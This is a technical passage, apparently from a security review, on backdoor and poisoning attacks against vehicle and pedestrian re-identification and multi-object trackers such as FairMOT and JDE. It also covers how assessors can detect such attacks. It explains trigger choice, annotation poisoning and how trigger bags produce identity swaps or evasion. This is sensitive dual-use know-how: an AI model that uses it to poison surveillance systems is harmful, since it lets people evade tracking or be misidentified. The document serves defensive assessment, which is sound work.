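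The main difference from people is that many vehicles are nearly identical. A car park may hold five white vans of the same model. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep-Learning-based Vehicle Re-Identification* (2024), overall appearance is inadequate because vehicles share colours, brands and models, so local details such as trim and windscreen inspection stickers may work better. *AI Oriented Large-Scale Video Management for Smart City* (2017) also mentions pendants and tissue boxes inside the car.

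Vehicle markings such as stickers are the kinds of objects an attacker would choose as triggers. A clean network that has learned to tell white vans apart by their stickers may match two different vans with the same sticker, and it may fail to match a van that has gained a sticker since its last sighting. Both errors would look like a backdoor. Comparison with a clean network therefore matters even more for vehicles than for people, and the assessor should test the suspected sticker on two vehicles of the same model as well as on two of different models.

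Similar vehicles also make it harder to impersonate a particular car. Nafzi (2020) notes in *Data Augmentation and Clustering for Vehicle Make/Model Classification* that cars of the same shape and colour have similar features and score higher against one another when the camera sees them from similar angles. A backdoor that moved a car's embedding towards one white Golf would also bring it close to the others. If the gallery held five pictures of each of 30 white Golfs, and the top ten were filled at random from those 150, the intended car would appear about 29% of the time. This doesn't matter for evasion, because a red lorry matched to any white Golf has escaped identification.

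Some possible triggers are easier to see than others. The last column of the table gives the ordinary effect that an assessor is most likely to mistake for a backdoor.

| Possible trigger | Where a camera can see it | What a clean network might do |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on the windscreen | Front only | Match vehicles with the same sticker |
| Company logo on one door | One side | Match vehicles of the same fleet |
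| Roof rack or roof box | Most directions | Fail to match the vehicle before and after fitting |
| Panel in an unusual colour | Depends on the panel | Match or separate vehicles because of the light |

A trigger visible from only one side would cause inconsistent errors. If a car with a trigger sticker on its windscreen passes a camera facing its front and then one facing its rear, only the first image contains the trigger, and the system may record two different cars. Pooling results from all the cameras would give a middling attack success rate even if the attack always works from the front, so assessors should report results by viewing direction.

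Small stickers also cover few pixels. On a car 1.8 m wide that spans 90 pixels, a 10 cm sticker is five pixels wide, while a 1.2 m roof rack is 60. A distinctive colour would do little to make up for small size, because apparent colour varies between images. *Methods of the Vehicle Re-identification* (2020) shows a grey car that looked almost white in sunlight and therefore scored high against white cars. *Trends in Vehicle Re-identification Past, Present, and Future* (2021) notes that different camera settings can also change a vehicle's apparent colour.

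A roof rack thus looks like the most practical of these triggers. It is large, visible from most sides and easy to remove. However, the same review notes that a load on a vehicle changes its shape, so even a clean network may fail to recognize a car after a roof box is added. Roof racks are also common. If 5% of ordinary cars in the test set had one and the backdoor caused 90% of searches for those cars to fail, benign accuracy would fall by 4.5 points. An odd-looking rack would work better for an attacker, provided the network learned that design and not roof racks in general.

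If a separate system reads licence plates, the operator can reject a match between two cars with different plate numbers, a check that isn't available for pedestrians. But *Vision-based Vehicle Re-identification in Bridge Scenario using Flock Similarity* (2024) recommends re-ID by appearance for some scenes because it needs less resolution than plate reading and handles occlusion better. Plates are often unreadable in those scenes, so operators often can't use this check where they rely most on appearance.

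A plate number is unlikely to work as a trigger when the car is small in the image, although it would appeal to an attacker because only one car would set it off and nobody would find it by testing stickers and roof racks. On a car 90 pixels wide, a European plate is about 26 pixels wide, or roughly three pixels per character. A re-ID network is unlikely to tell one number from another at that size. If the dataset's publisher has blurred the plates, the network can't learn a number from those pictures at all.

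Travel time can expose some false matches even when no plate is legible. Wu, Qian and colleagues combine appearance with location and time in *A Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking System based on City-Scale Vehicle Re-ID*. Such a system could reject a match that requires a van to cross the city in ten seconds. It would be less useful against a false match with another van that passed the same junction a moment earlier.

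## How a corrupted embedding becomes a tracking error

In a search, a corrupted embedding puts the wrong picture in the results. A tracker uses the position and movement of each box as well as its embedding, and it must give each person in a frame a different identity number. A backdoor that works in a search may therefore cause no tracking error, or an error the attacker did not intend.

### Association in FairMOT, step by step

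Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *FairMOT*, describe how their tracker links boxes over time, and a modified copy of its code on Hugging Face supplies some details. For each new frame, the tracker does the following:

1. It predicts where each existing track's box should be. A Kalman filter works this out from the track's past positions and speed, and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
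2. It compares every track with every new box. The appearance distance *D<sub>r</sub>* is one minus the cosine similarity between the box's embedding and the embedding stored for the track. The motion distance *D<sub>m</sub>*, called the Mahalanobis distance, is the gap between the predicted and actual boxes, measured relative to the uncertainty.
3. It sets the cost of a pair to infinity if the motion distance is too large. This is the motion gate. For all other pairs, the cost is *D* = 0.98*D<sub>r</sub>* + 0.02*D<sub>m</sub>*.
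4. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. Each track gets at most one box, and no pair may cost more than 0.4.
5. It tries to match the remaining tracks and boxes by position alone. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It must be at least 0.5.
6. It starts new tracks for the boxes still left over. It marks the leftover tracks as lost and keeps them for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, in case the person reappears.

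Motion can affect matching despite its weight of 0.02, because *D<sub>m</sub>* has a much wider range than *D<sub>r</sub>*. In a copy of the matching code on Hugging Face, the motion gate rejects pairs whose *D<sub>m</sub>* exceeds 9.49, the 95% point of a chi-square distribution with four degrees of freedom. Motion can therefore add up to 0.19 to the cost of a pair, nearly half of the maximum that step 4 allows.

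Lost tracks take part in step 4 but not in step 5, so someone who has just been behind a pillar can get their number back only if the embedding matches. A person in continuous view can keep their number through box overlap even if their embedding goes wrong. A backdoor should therefore do more damage just after an occlusion.

### A worked assignment

Suppose Ana is on track A and Ben on track B. In the next frame, the detector finds Ana at box *a* and Ben at box *b*, and Ana's trigger bag has just come into view. All four pairs pass the motion gate, and their combined costs are:

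| | Box *a* (Ana with the bag) | Box *b* (Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Track A (Ana) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Track B (Ben) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The backdoor has worked as an impersonation, because Ana's box is far closer to Ben's track than to her own. But the algorithm minimises the total cost, which is 0.50 + 0.12 = 0.62 for the correct pairing and 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 for the exchanged one. Without a limit on individual costs, both people therefore keep their numbers.

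The limit of 0.4 changes the result because of how the code applies it. The code passes the limit to the solver, which can then leave tracks and boxes unmatched at a charge of half the limit, or 0.20, for each. The four cheapest options are:

| Pairs chosen | Cost of the pairs | Charge for leftovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–*a* | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| B–*b* | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| A–*a* and B–*b* | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
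| B–*a* and A–*b* | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |

The tracker therefore assigns Ben's number to Ana. If the code solved the assignment first and applied the limit afterwards, it would choose the correct pairing, discard A–*a* for exceeding the 0.4 limit, and probably reunite Ana with her track in step 5. An assessor should check whether a tracker applies the limit during or after the assignment. Ultralytics' current tracking library also passes the limit to the solver.

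Track A and Ben's box are now left over. Ben takes Ana's number only if his box and the predicted box for track A have an IoU of at least 0.5. If the two boxes are the same size and at the same height in the image, they can be offset by at most a third of their width, so Ben would have to be almost directly in front of Ana or behind her. Otherwise track A becomes lost and Ben starts a new track, which leaves Ana with Ben's old number, Ben with a new one, and no one with Ana's old number.

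Being the nearest neighbour of the target's track is thus not enough for an identity swap. The attack could even fail at the first stage. If Ben's box were 0.05 from his own track instead of 0.12, choosing B–*b* alone would cost 0.45, less than B–*a*. Ana's box would then be left for step 5, where it would probably overlap her own track. Once A–*a* is above the limit, Ana has to look more like Ben's stored appearance than Ben does, which is hard because a person's appearance changes little from one frame to the next.

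That competition disappears if Ben is hidden, for example because he has just walked behind a pillar, and only Ana's box remains. The assignment cost is 0.28 if her box goes to track B, including the penalty for leaving track A unmatched, and 0.70 if it goes to track A. The tracker therefore gives Ana Ben's number, as long as she is close enough to his predicted position to pass the motion gate. When Ben reappears, his track is already in use, so he is likely to get a new number.

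### Why the sum of the costs matters

The bag changes the costs for Ana's box but not for Ben's. Ignoring the limit, an exchange beats the correct pairing only if

(A–*a*) − (B–*a*) > (A–*b*) − (B–*b*).

The left side is how much closer Ana's box is to Ben's track than to her own. The right side is how much closer Ben's box is to his own track than to Ana's. Here the two sides are 0.42 and 0.48, so the exchange fails. If Ana and Ben wore similar clothes, the right side would be smaller and the backdoor would need to move Ana's embedding less.

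Published attacks on trackers can help check this reasoning, although none of the four used here is a backdoor. They leave the network unchanged and alter either the video frames or the way the attacker walks. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvTraj, an attack in which the attacker changes speed abruptly near another person so that the tracker's motion predictions go wrong. Wang and colleagues found that getting close to the target's predicted box is not enough, because the sum for the correct assignment can still be lower. The attacker also has to bring the prediction for their own track close to the target.

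When AdvTraj met both conditions, it swapped the numbers in every simulated run against SORT, a tracker that uses only motion, and in up to 93% of runs against five other trackers. People who walked simpler versions of its manoeuvres succeeded in up to 45% of real-world trials. Someone carrying a trigger bag could presumably use the same manoeuvres to create the box overlap that a full swap needs, though none of these experiments tested the combination.

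### How the stored embedding changes

FairMOT compares a new box with a running average of the track's appearance. After each match, the code updates the stored embedding *s* with the new embedding *e*,

*s<sub>t</sub>* = 0.9*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 0.1*e<sub>t</sub>*,

and rescales the result to length one. Without the rescaling, which slows the change slightly, the old appearance keeps a weight of 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> after *k* matched frames. That is 48% after seven frames and 10% after 22. With a smoothing weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9, one frame would be enough to halve it.

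Heavier smoothing of a track's stored appearance makes a short attack much less effective. In *Supplementary Materials for FnF Attack*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues altered three video frames so that the detector missed the real person and reported several false boxes nearby. The tracker can then assign the person's number to a false box, and may give the real person a different number when the attack stops. Against FairMOT on MOT17, the success rate was 4.65% with a smoothing weight of 0.9 and 58.25% with a weight of 0.5. After three frames, a weight of 0.9 retains 73% of the old appearance, while a weight of 0.5 retains only 12.5%.

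Zhou and colleagues also made the embeddings of the false boxes resemble the real person's. At a weight of 0.9, this raised the success rate to 51.14%, so most of FairMOT's resistance to the first attack came from the embedding. A backdoor that corrupts the embedding could remove that resistance.

A trigger that stays in view has a different effect from a three-frame attack because the tracker can adapt to it. Suppose Ana is walking alone when the bag swings into view and the appearance distance between her box and her track jumps to 0.50. Step 4 fails, but step 5 matches her by overlap, and the code then updates the track's stored embedding. If her triggered embedding stays constant, the distance falls to 0.42 after one overlap match and to 0.36 after two. If the motion cost is small, step 4 can then match her again, and no tracking error has occurred.

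If Ana is already carrying the bag when she enters the scene, her track starts with the triggered embedding and there is no sudden change. The association procedure suggests that, within one camera, a backdoor will cause errors mainly when the trigger appears or disappears near other people or during an occlusion. Two people with the same trigger may also exchange track numbers when they cross, since their embeddings are similar and only the small motion term separates them. Both of these predictions are inferences from the code rather than measured results.

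### How long a swap lasts

The tracker can reverse a swap if the bag turns out of view while Ana and Ben are still close together. Track A has followed Ben for only a few frames, so its stored embedding is still mostly Ana's. Track B has followed Ana, but the trigger made her embedding resemble Ben's, so the track's stored embedding is still close to his. The correct pairing is probably the better match again, so both people get their old numbers back.

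Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025) encountered a similar problem in *BankTweak*, an attack on trackers that store a bank of recent embeddings for each person. If they only exchanged two people's embeddings in one frame, the identity numbers reverted as soon as the attack stopped, because the banks still held the original embeddings. They therefore used three frames to plant misleading embeddings in the banks and two more to cause the switch, without moving any boxes. For Deep SORT on MOT17, identity switches outside the attacked frames rose from 173 to 877. The attack did little damage without the manipulation of the last two frames.

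Shin and colleagues obtained this result with the motion gate opened as far as possible, a setting that defeats attacks that work by moving boxes. Their own attack became stronger as the gate opened, because people farther apart could exchange numbers. A backdoor that changes only the embedding should benefit in the same way. A wider gate therefore protects against one kind of attack but helps the other, so an assessor should test a tracker at the setting its operator uses.

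The gate can also make a swap permanent. If Ana and Ben walk apart before the bag disappears, track A predicts a box near Ben, too far from Ana to match her. Her clean embedding no longer fits track B, but she still matches it by box overlap, and after several more frames the track has adapted to her ordinary appearance. A trigger visible only while two people cross could therefore cause an error that lasts as long as they stay in view.

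The tracker attack TraSw gives the best available measure of what changing embeddings alone can do (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*). Once two people's boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.2, TraSw adds faint noise to the video to push each person's embedding away from that person's track and towards the other's. The full attack also moves the boxes. The table shows the share of attacks on FairMOT that succeeded on MOT17 within a given number of altered frames.

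| Attack | 1 frame | 5 frames | 10 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 8.8% | 38.5% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Boxes only | 9.7% | 51.1% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Both | 14.0% | 63.4% | 81.8% | 91.0% |

A corrupted embedding can break a track, but usually not in a single frame. The success rate for a trigger bag would probably be lower, because Lin and colleagues changed both people's embeddings and the bag changes only the wearer's. They also counted an attack as successful if the person was no longer on the original track afterwards, whether or not the two people had swapped track numbers. The second row doesn't test motion alone, because FairMOT reads the embedding at the centre of the box, so moving the box can change the embedding.

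In one example, Lin and colleagues altered two frames, and the exchanged numbers persisted until the end of the video. They also report that around 80% of tracked people in most scenes, and around 90% in the most crowded ones, overlapped someone else enough to be attacked.

### One camera and several

Within one camera, a tracker can often match people by position without relying on appearance. Stadler (2022) notes in *Modelling Ambiguous Assignments for Multi Person Tracking in Crowds* that association is easy when people are far apart. If Ana is alone in a corridor, the motion gate excludes everyone else and box overlap can keep her on her track, so the tracker's output may look normal even when her embedding is completely wrong. Normal output on a quiet scene is therefore weak evidence that the network has no backdoor.

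When Ana walks out of one camera's view and into another's, the system has no predicted box to match her against. It has to compare her with everyone who recently left the first camera, and perhaps with people from several others. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar difference between tracking, which makes a few one-to-one matches between consecutive frames, and re-ID, which compares a query with many candidates. Matching across cameras is much closer to re-ID, so the ranking tests for evasion and impersonation should predict its errors better than they predict errors within one camera.

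Travel time can expose false matches between vehicles, and it can also reduce the number of candidates when matching people. Suppose two cameras are 120 metres apart and people walk at one to two metres per second. Someone who enters the second view must have left the first between 60 and 120 seconds earlier. If 20 people leave the first view each minute, about 20 candidates remain, instead of the thousands who passed during the day. Impersonating someone who left an hour ago would fail. The limit does not help against evasion, because if Ana's embedding matches none of the 20, the system gives her a new number even though she is among them.

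The bag's effect also depends on which embedding the system passes on. If it uses FairMOT's smoothed embedding, about 90% of the weight comes from the last 22 matched frames. The bag could then dominate Ana's stored appearance if it is visible during the last second before she leaves the first view, but would have little effect if it is visible only at the start. Systems that average over the whole track would be less sensitive to when the bag is visible.

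A tracking error in the first camera can carry over to the second even if the second camera matches people correctly. If Ana and Ben swap track numbers in the first view and the bag then disappears, each track's stored embedding gradually adapts to the person the track now follows. The second camera can then match both people to the correct recent tracks and still attach Ben's earlier history to Ana. Travel-time limits won't reveal the error, because both journeys are physically possible.

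### What the tracking metrics reveal

Tracking papers commonly report three measures of identity errors. One is the number of ID switches, which is how many times a person's ID changes from one tracked frame to the next. It does not depend on how long the wrong ID lasts.

IDF1 measures how consistently the tracker identifies people over a whole video. The scoring program pairs each real person with at most one track, choosing the pairs that give the most correctly identified boxes. If IDTP is the number of those boxes, IDFP the number of other boxes in the tracker's output, and IDFN the number of real boxes without a correct identity, then

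IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN).

HOTA combines detection accuracy (DetA) and association accuracy (AssA) as √(DetA × AssA), averaged over several thresholds for how well a box must fit. Each correctly detected box belongs to a real person and a track. Its association score is the number of correct boxes that belong to both that person and that track, divided by the number of boxes that belong to either. AssA is the average of this score over all correctly detected boxes.

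As an example, suppose Ana and Ben are each visible for 100 frames, every box is perfect, and the error begins after frame 60.

| Outcome | ID switches | IDF1 | AssA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets a new number and Ben keeps his | 1 | 80% | 76.0% |
| Ana takes Ben's number and Ben gets a new one | 2 | 60% | 43.9% |
| Ana and Ben exchange numbers permanently | 2 | 60% | 35.7% |
| They exchange numbers for five frames, then change back | 4 | 95% | 86.1% |

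The short exchange produces the most ID switches but does the least lasting harm. IDF1 reflects how long an error lasts much better than the switch count does, but it gives the same score whether Ben gets a new number or takes Ana's. AssA separates these two cases because it also penalises track A for containing both people. MOTA, an older score that combines missed boxes, false boxes and ID switches, would still be 99% for the permanent exchange.

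None of the scores in the table show who received whose number, so an assessor testing for impersonation has to inspect the tracks and record whether the wearer took the intended target's number. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between an ID switch, where the target may just get a new number, and an ID transfer, where an existing number moves to the wrong person.

Comparing scores across attacks also requires care when papers define the measures differently. Shin and colleagues give AssA as 1 − (ID switches / real tracks), but their results cannot come from that formula. For Deep SORT on MOT17, it would imply 771 real tracks in the clean run and 2,005 in the attacked run, although both runs use the same videos. They may have used the standard scoring program and misstated the formula, in which case the fall in AssA from 77.57% to 56.25% is still informative.

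Counting ID switches within each camera does not reveal identity errors between cameras. If a tracker gives Ana one ID for all 60 of her frames in the first view and another for all 40 in the second, each view scored separately has zero ID switches and an IDF1 of 100%. When the views are scored together and Ana is expected to keep the same ID in both, her IDF1 is 60%.

All of these scores can stay high when a backdoor affects few people. If the video with Ana and Ben contained 98 others, each tracked perfectly for 100 frames, a permanent exchange would leave the overall IDF1 at 99.2%. An assessor should film the same walk with and without the trigger, then score the wearer and the people nearby separately. Walks that include a close crossing and a brief occlusion are the most informative because appearance decides the match at those moments.

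## Where a backdoor can sit in JDE and FairMOT

A tracker can give a person the wrong ID because it computed a bad embedding or drew a bad box. In Deep SORT, one network detects people and another computes their embeddings, so these faults have separate sources. JDE and FairMOT do both jobs with a single network, so a poisoned frame can affect the boxes, the embeddings or both.

*Towards Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced JDE (joint detection and embedding) to make tracking faster. A separate re-ID network has to process every detected person, so it slows down in a crowd. JDE computes all the embeddings in the same pass as the boxes. It ran at 22 frames per second with an IDF1 of 66.2%, while a strong pair of separate networks reached 69.6% at 7.6 frames per second.

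### The shared backbone and its outputs

Both networks take in the whole frame, normally at 1088 × 608 pixels, instead of a crop of one person. The backbone, the large part that all the outputs share, turns the frame into feature maps, which are grids where each cell holds numbers describing the picture around that point. A few more layers for each output then turn these numbers into boxes and embeddings.

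JDE starts from anchors, which are template boxes of preset sizes, all three times as tall as they are wide. For each anchor, the network predicts whether the box contains a person and how to adjust its edges. It also computes an embedding for every cell.

FairMOT has no anchors. It predicts a heatmap with a peak at the centre of each person, the size of each box, and a small correction to the box's position. The tracker takes each person's embedding from the cell at the peak. Zhang and colleagues dropped anchors because one anchor can cover two people and several anchors can match the same person, which makes the embedding harder to train. In their tests on MOT17, taking embeddings at the centre instead of at the anchors cut identity switches from 434 to 299.

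| | JDE | FairMOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | DarkNet-53 with a feature pyramid | DLA-34 |
| Width of a map cell, in frame pixels | 8, 16 and 32 (three maps) | 4 |
| Detection outputs | Person or background, and box adjustments, for four anchors per cell | Heatmap of centres, position correction, box size |
| Length of the embedding | 512 | 128 |
| Cells that train the embedding | Every cell with an anchor that fits the person | The cell at the person's centre |
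| Learned loss weights | 9 | 2 |

### How training balances boxes against identities

Both trackers train the embedding with the identity loss alone, on about 8,700 people in the six-dataset mixture that both papers use. Wang and colleagues also tried the triplet loss, but at a threshold that accepted 10% of false matches, the resulting embedding accepted only 42.2% of true matches, compared with 88.2% for the one trained with the identity loss.

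The detection outputs have their own losses. In FairMOT, *L*<sub>det</sub> grows when the heatmap is weak at a person's centre or strong elsewhere, and when the size or position of a box is wrong. The total loss is

*L* = ½(e<sup>−*w*₁</sup>*L*<sub>det</sub> + e<sup>−*w*₂</sup>*L*<sub>ID</sub> + *w*₁ + *w*₂),

where training adjusts *w*₁ and *w*₂ along with the rest of the network. JDE uses the same kind of formula, with a separate weight for each of its three losses on each of its three maps.

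If the identity loss stays constant, the derivative of the total loss with respect to *w*₂ is ½(1 − e<sup>−*w*₂</sup>*L*<sub>ID</sub>), which is zero when e<sup>*w*₂</sup> = *L*<sub>ID</sub>. The weight on the identity loss therefore settles at 1/*L*<sub>ID</sub>, ignoring the factor of ½. A large loss gets a small weight, which keeps it from dominating training.

Poisoning changes this balancing for every box, clean or poisoned. Suppose clean boxes have an average identity loss of 0.5, so the weight is 2. If the attacker gives 5% of the boxes false identity numbers, each with a loss of 6, the average rises to 0.78 and the weight gradually falls to 1.29. Every box then counts about a third less in identity training. As the network learns the backdoor, the loss falls and the weight rises again.

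JDE's detection and embedding outputs share a backbone, but one can be nearly useless while the other works well if their losses aren't balanced. When Wang and colleagues gave all the losses equal weight, the embedding loss dominated the rest. Detection AP, which scores the boxes and not a ranked search, was 6.8%, compared with 83.0% for learned weights. The same network had the best embeddings in the comparison, accepting 94.8% of true matches.

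### What each altered annotation reaches

Every person in a training frame has a box and, in some datasets, an identity number. An attacker who adds a trigger to a person can also change either annotation. The table shows what the network would then learn from the losses. Its last column is inference, because neither tracker paper deals with poisoning.

| Change to people with the trigger | Effect on the detection output | Effect on the embedding output | Expected symptom |
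|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the box | Treats them as background | No training on them | Missed person |
| Move the box | Draws the box beside them | Trains on the wrong part of the frame | Broken track, sometimes a neighbour's number |
| Resize the box | Draws a box of the wrong size | Little or none in FairMOT | Broken track |
| Change the identity number | None directly | Links the trigger to someone else | Wrong identity, mainly after an occlusion |
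| Delete the identity number | None directly | No training on them | Probably none |

All the changes that affect a loss also affect the backbone, because training passes the correction for each output down into the layers below.

Removing Ana's box changes the target heatmap value at her centre from one to zero. Her clean pictures still have boxes, so the model learns the bag as the cue for "background". When someone later carries the bag, the heatmap has no peak at their position, and the tracker never uses their embedding. If the bag stays in view for more than 30 frames, the tracker drops the old track, and the person gets a new number once the bag is out of sight.

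Detectors can learn this kind of behaviour thoroughly. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) made a general object detector miss 97.69% of objects when a picture of a mug was in the frame, while its mAP on clean images fell only from 72.24% to 71.12%. The attacker controls the whole training process and poisons 70% of the images, so the result shows little about what a small amount of poisoned data could do.

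Moving a box can corrupt both outputs. Suppose Ana is 50 pixels wide and the attacker moves her box 40 pixels to the right, which is ten cells on FairMOT's map. The identity loss takes the embedding from that spot, which may show the pavement or Ben, and trains it to represent Ana. After training, the box of anyone with the bag would jump sideways. Its IoU with the predicted box would be about 0.11, far below the 0.5 FairMOT needs to match a track by overlap.

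If the attacker shrinks the box around its centre instead, FairMOT still takes the embedding from the same cell. A box scaled to a fraction *s* of its true width and height has an IoU of *s*² with the true box, so it fails the overlap test when *s* is below about 71%. The embedding could in principle still match the box to its track, but the motion gate also considers the box's height, and a box that suddenly halves in height would probably fail it. In JDE, resizing can also affect the embedding, because a smaller box fits smaller anchors, which may belong to a different map.

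Labeling Ana with Ben's identity number works much as it does in a re-ID network, so evasion and trigger-to-trigger matching again seem more likely than impersonation of a chosen person. The attacker has to avoid frames that contain the real Ben, since two people in one frame can't have the same number and a short script would find the duplicate.

### How video data changes the attack

Poisoning rates for trackers can refer to frames or to boxes, and the two can differ greatly. The MOT-16 part of the training mixture has about 112,000 boxes. Wang and colleagues list 53,000 images for it, but their total of 54,000 for all six datasets adds up only if the real number is about 5,300, which gives about 21 people per frame. An attacker who changes one person's annotation in each of 5% of those frames alters about 0.24% of the boxes.

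False identity numbers are also harder to spot by counting the images of each identity in tracking data than in re-identification data. MOT-16 has about 500 identities with more than 200 boxes each on average, while Market-1501 has about 17 pictures per person. Fifty false boxes would quadruple the size of a typical Market-1501 identity but add less than a quarter to a typical MOT-16 one.

Consecutive frames may make the trigger easier to learn. If the attacker paints a bag onto Ana in one frame and labels her with Ben's number, the next frame shows her in almost the same pose, without the bag and with her own number. The bag is nearly the only difference that can explain the change of label. A collection of separate photographs rarely contains such close pairs. This is an inference that no published experiment seems to have tested on a joint tracker.

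Two of the six datasets in the mixture, ETH and CityPersons, have boxes but no identity numbers to falsify. Their boxes make up about 14% of the total. JDE gives these boxes the identity number −1 and leaves them out of the identity loss. An attacker who can poison only these two datasets can hide people and affect the shared backbone, but can't directly link a bag to Ben.

FairMOT can also learn embeddings without identity labels. Zhang and colleagues did this on CrowdHuman, a dataset of separate images with boxes, by treating each box as a different person and training on altered copies of the image. Further training on MOT17 gave an IDF1 of 75.6%, higher than the 72.8% they got with the labelled mixture and MOT17. If an attacker painted the same bag onto many people in this kind of training, each person would still be a separate class. The identity loss would push them apart despite the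 shared bag, so an embedding backdoor should be harder to plant. Removing boxes should work as well as before.

When a tracker uses separate networks for detection and re-ID, one poisoned dataset usually affects only one of them. Market-1501 contains only crops, so poisoning it can corrupt the re-ID network but can't make the detector miss anybody. A poisoned box-only dataset affects only the detector, unless the developer also cuts the re-ID crops from it. In a joint tracker, someone who supplies annotated training video with identity numbers can attack both detection and re-ID.

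### Telling a bad box from a bad embedding

A rise in identity switches does not show which output caused it. On the MOT-16 test videos, JDE had 1,544 switches, compared with 781 for Deep SORT. The main cause was inaccurate boxes where people overlapped, although Wang and colleagues first suspected that JDE's embeddings were weaker than those of a separate network. Replacing JDE's embeddings with separately trained ones hardly changed the number of switches or the IDF1. Someone who counts switches could therefore mistake a backdoor that disturbs only the boxes for an attack on the embedding.

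Both tracker papers test embeddings at boxes drawn by human annotators, so detection errors can't affect the score. An assessor can do the same with footage of people with and without the suspected bag, using a clean tracker to allow for the clothing that the bag hides. If the embeddings at the annotated boxes still match but the tracker loses the wearer, the fault is probably in the detection output. If the tracker draws the right boxes but the embeddings in them no longer match, the fault is more likely in the embedding output. If both go wrong, the fault may be in the backbone, or the attacker may have poisoned both kinds of annotation.

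The assessor can also run the tracker on box overlap alone. Any error that remains can't come from the embeddings. Ordinary errors become more common without embeddings, so the assessor needs to compare the results with those of a clean tracker run the same way. On MOT17, FairMOT with overlap alone had 648 identity switches and an IDF1 of 67.2%, compared with 299 and 72.8% for the full system.

### Published backdoors in trackers

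Two studies plant backdoors in multi-object trackers. Neither abstract describes an attack on the embedding itself or a targeted identity swap.

Zhang and Lang (2026), in *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning*, poison a small part of the training data so that an object with the trigger evades tracking. They compute a different trigger for each sample from the video frames' feature maps at several scales, and choose which frames to poison by analysing the motion between frames. According to the abstract, the attack significantly degrades both joint trackers and trackers with a separate detection step. The abstract gives no poisoning rate or numerical results, and it does not name the trackers, so it is unclear from the abstract whether JDE or FairMOT was tested.

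The phrase "suppressed feature learning" suggests that the trigger weakens the features a network needs to detect the object. In a joint tracker, that would affect the backbone and therefore both the detection and embedding outputs, although a missing box would hide any damage to the embedding. Computing a trigger for each sample also suggests that the attacker can edit the video while the tracker is in use. Both points are inferences from the abstract.

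*Towards Robust Dual-Trigger Physical Backdoor Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* is closer to the case of the bag. It plants two triggers in one model, one that makes an object disappear and another that changes the size of its box. The attacker alters a few video frames and doesn't need to know how the victim trains the tracker. The method optimises the triggers with a contrastive loss to keep the network from confusing them, and varies their appearance to imitate real conditions. The abstract reports significant damage to state-of-the-art trackers in digital and physical tests, but it too gives no figures and names no trackers.

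The studies broadly support the annotation analysis's predictions that removing boxes causes disappearance and resizing them causes resized detections. They offer no such support for the rows on identity numbers. The nearest evidence for those rows comes from the re-ID attacks by Sun and colleagues and from *BankTweak*, which produced lasting identity switches through the embeddings, but by altering video after training. An embedding backdoor in JDE or FairMOT seems likely to work because their identity losses are so similar to those used in re-ID, but nobody appears to have published one.

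### Does sharing a backbone help the attacker?

Sharing could help an attacker because a feature learned for one output is available to the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on detection alone and left its embedding output at random starting values. At a threshold that let through 10% of false matches, the network accepted 36.7% of true matches, compared with 10% for random scores and 90.9% for the fully trained version. Features learned for detection therefore carry some information about appearance, even when the embedding output is untrained. If removed boxes have trained the backbone to respond strongly to a purple bag, that response would probably shift the wearer's embedding too, though not towards anyone the attacker has chosen.

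The two tasks also conflict, because detection needs features that are similar for all people, while re-ID needs features that tell them apart. In the same experiment, detection AP was 76.1% without identity training and 75.1% with it. An attacker who adds many false identities gives the backbone more to learn, which may lower accuracy on clean video enough for an operator to notice. But the drop may be small, because a rule such as "a purple bag means Ben" is simple compared with recognising thousands of people.

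Low resolution is a bigger obstacle for a small trigger. If a person is 100 pixels high in the frame, a 30 cm bag is about 18 pixels, or four to five cells on FairMOT's map and about two on JDE's finest one. A separate re-ID network starts from the same pixels but can apply all its layers to that one crop. The trigger's position may also matter. FairMOT takes the embedding from the middle of the box, which is close to where a shoulder bag hangs but about 12 cells from the shoes. But the network's layers combine information over a wider area, so shoes could still work as a trigger.

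Joint trackers process the whole frame, so they may also respond to an object that nobody is carrying, whereas a separate re-ID network receives only what is inside the crop. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the mug affected objects elsewhere in the picture, but their detector has a component that relates every part of the image to every other part. JDE and FairMOT rely on convolutions, which mostly combine nearby areas, so any such effect should weaken with distance. An assessor could easily test this by putting the bag on the ground a metre from the person.

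Sharing seems to make disappearance attacks more complete, because without the box the tracker doesn't use the embedding either. Whether it makes identity attacks easier is unclear. Zhang and Lang report damage to both kinds of tracker in their abstract, but not which kind was damaged more.

### What replacing or fine-tuning one part leaves behind

Suppose a developer replaces a suspect embedding output and trains the new one on clean identities without changing the backbone. Any backdoor that makes people disappear remains. A backdoor entirely in the old embedding output is gone, as it would be if the altered last layer were replaced in the face-recognition attack by Zehavi and colleagues. But if the backbone responds strongly to the bag, the new output still receives that response. Clean training won't teach the new output to associate the bag with Ben, but it won't teach it to ignore the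 bag either if none of the clean pictures contains one. Evasion could therefore survive a repair that stops impersonation. No experiment on a joint tracker has tested this.

A clean, separate re-ID network is a more thorough replacement, because it works from the crop and doesn't use the old backbone. When Wang and colleagues made a similar swap, tracking accuracy hardly changed, so the main drawback is probably slower tracking, especially in crowds. If the detector draws no box around a person, the new network has no crop to work from.

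Replacing the detector may restore Ana's box, but if the tracker still takes her embedding from the old network, a backdoor in that network remains. The repair could even reveal wrong identities that the missing boxes had hidden.

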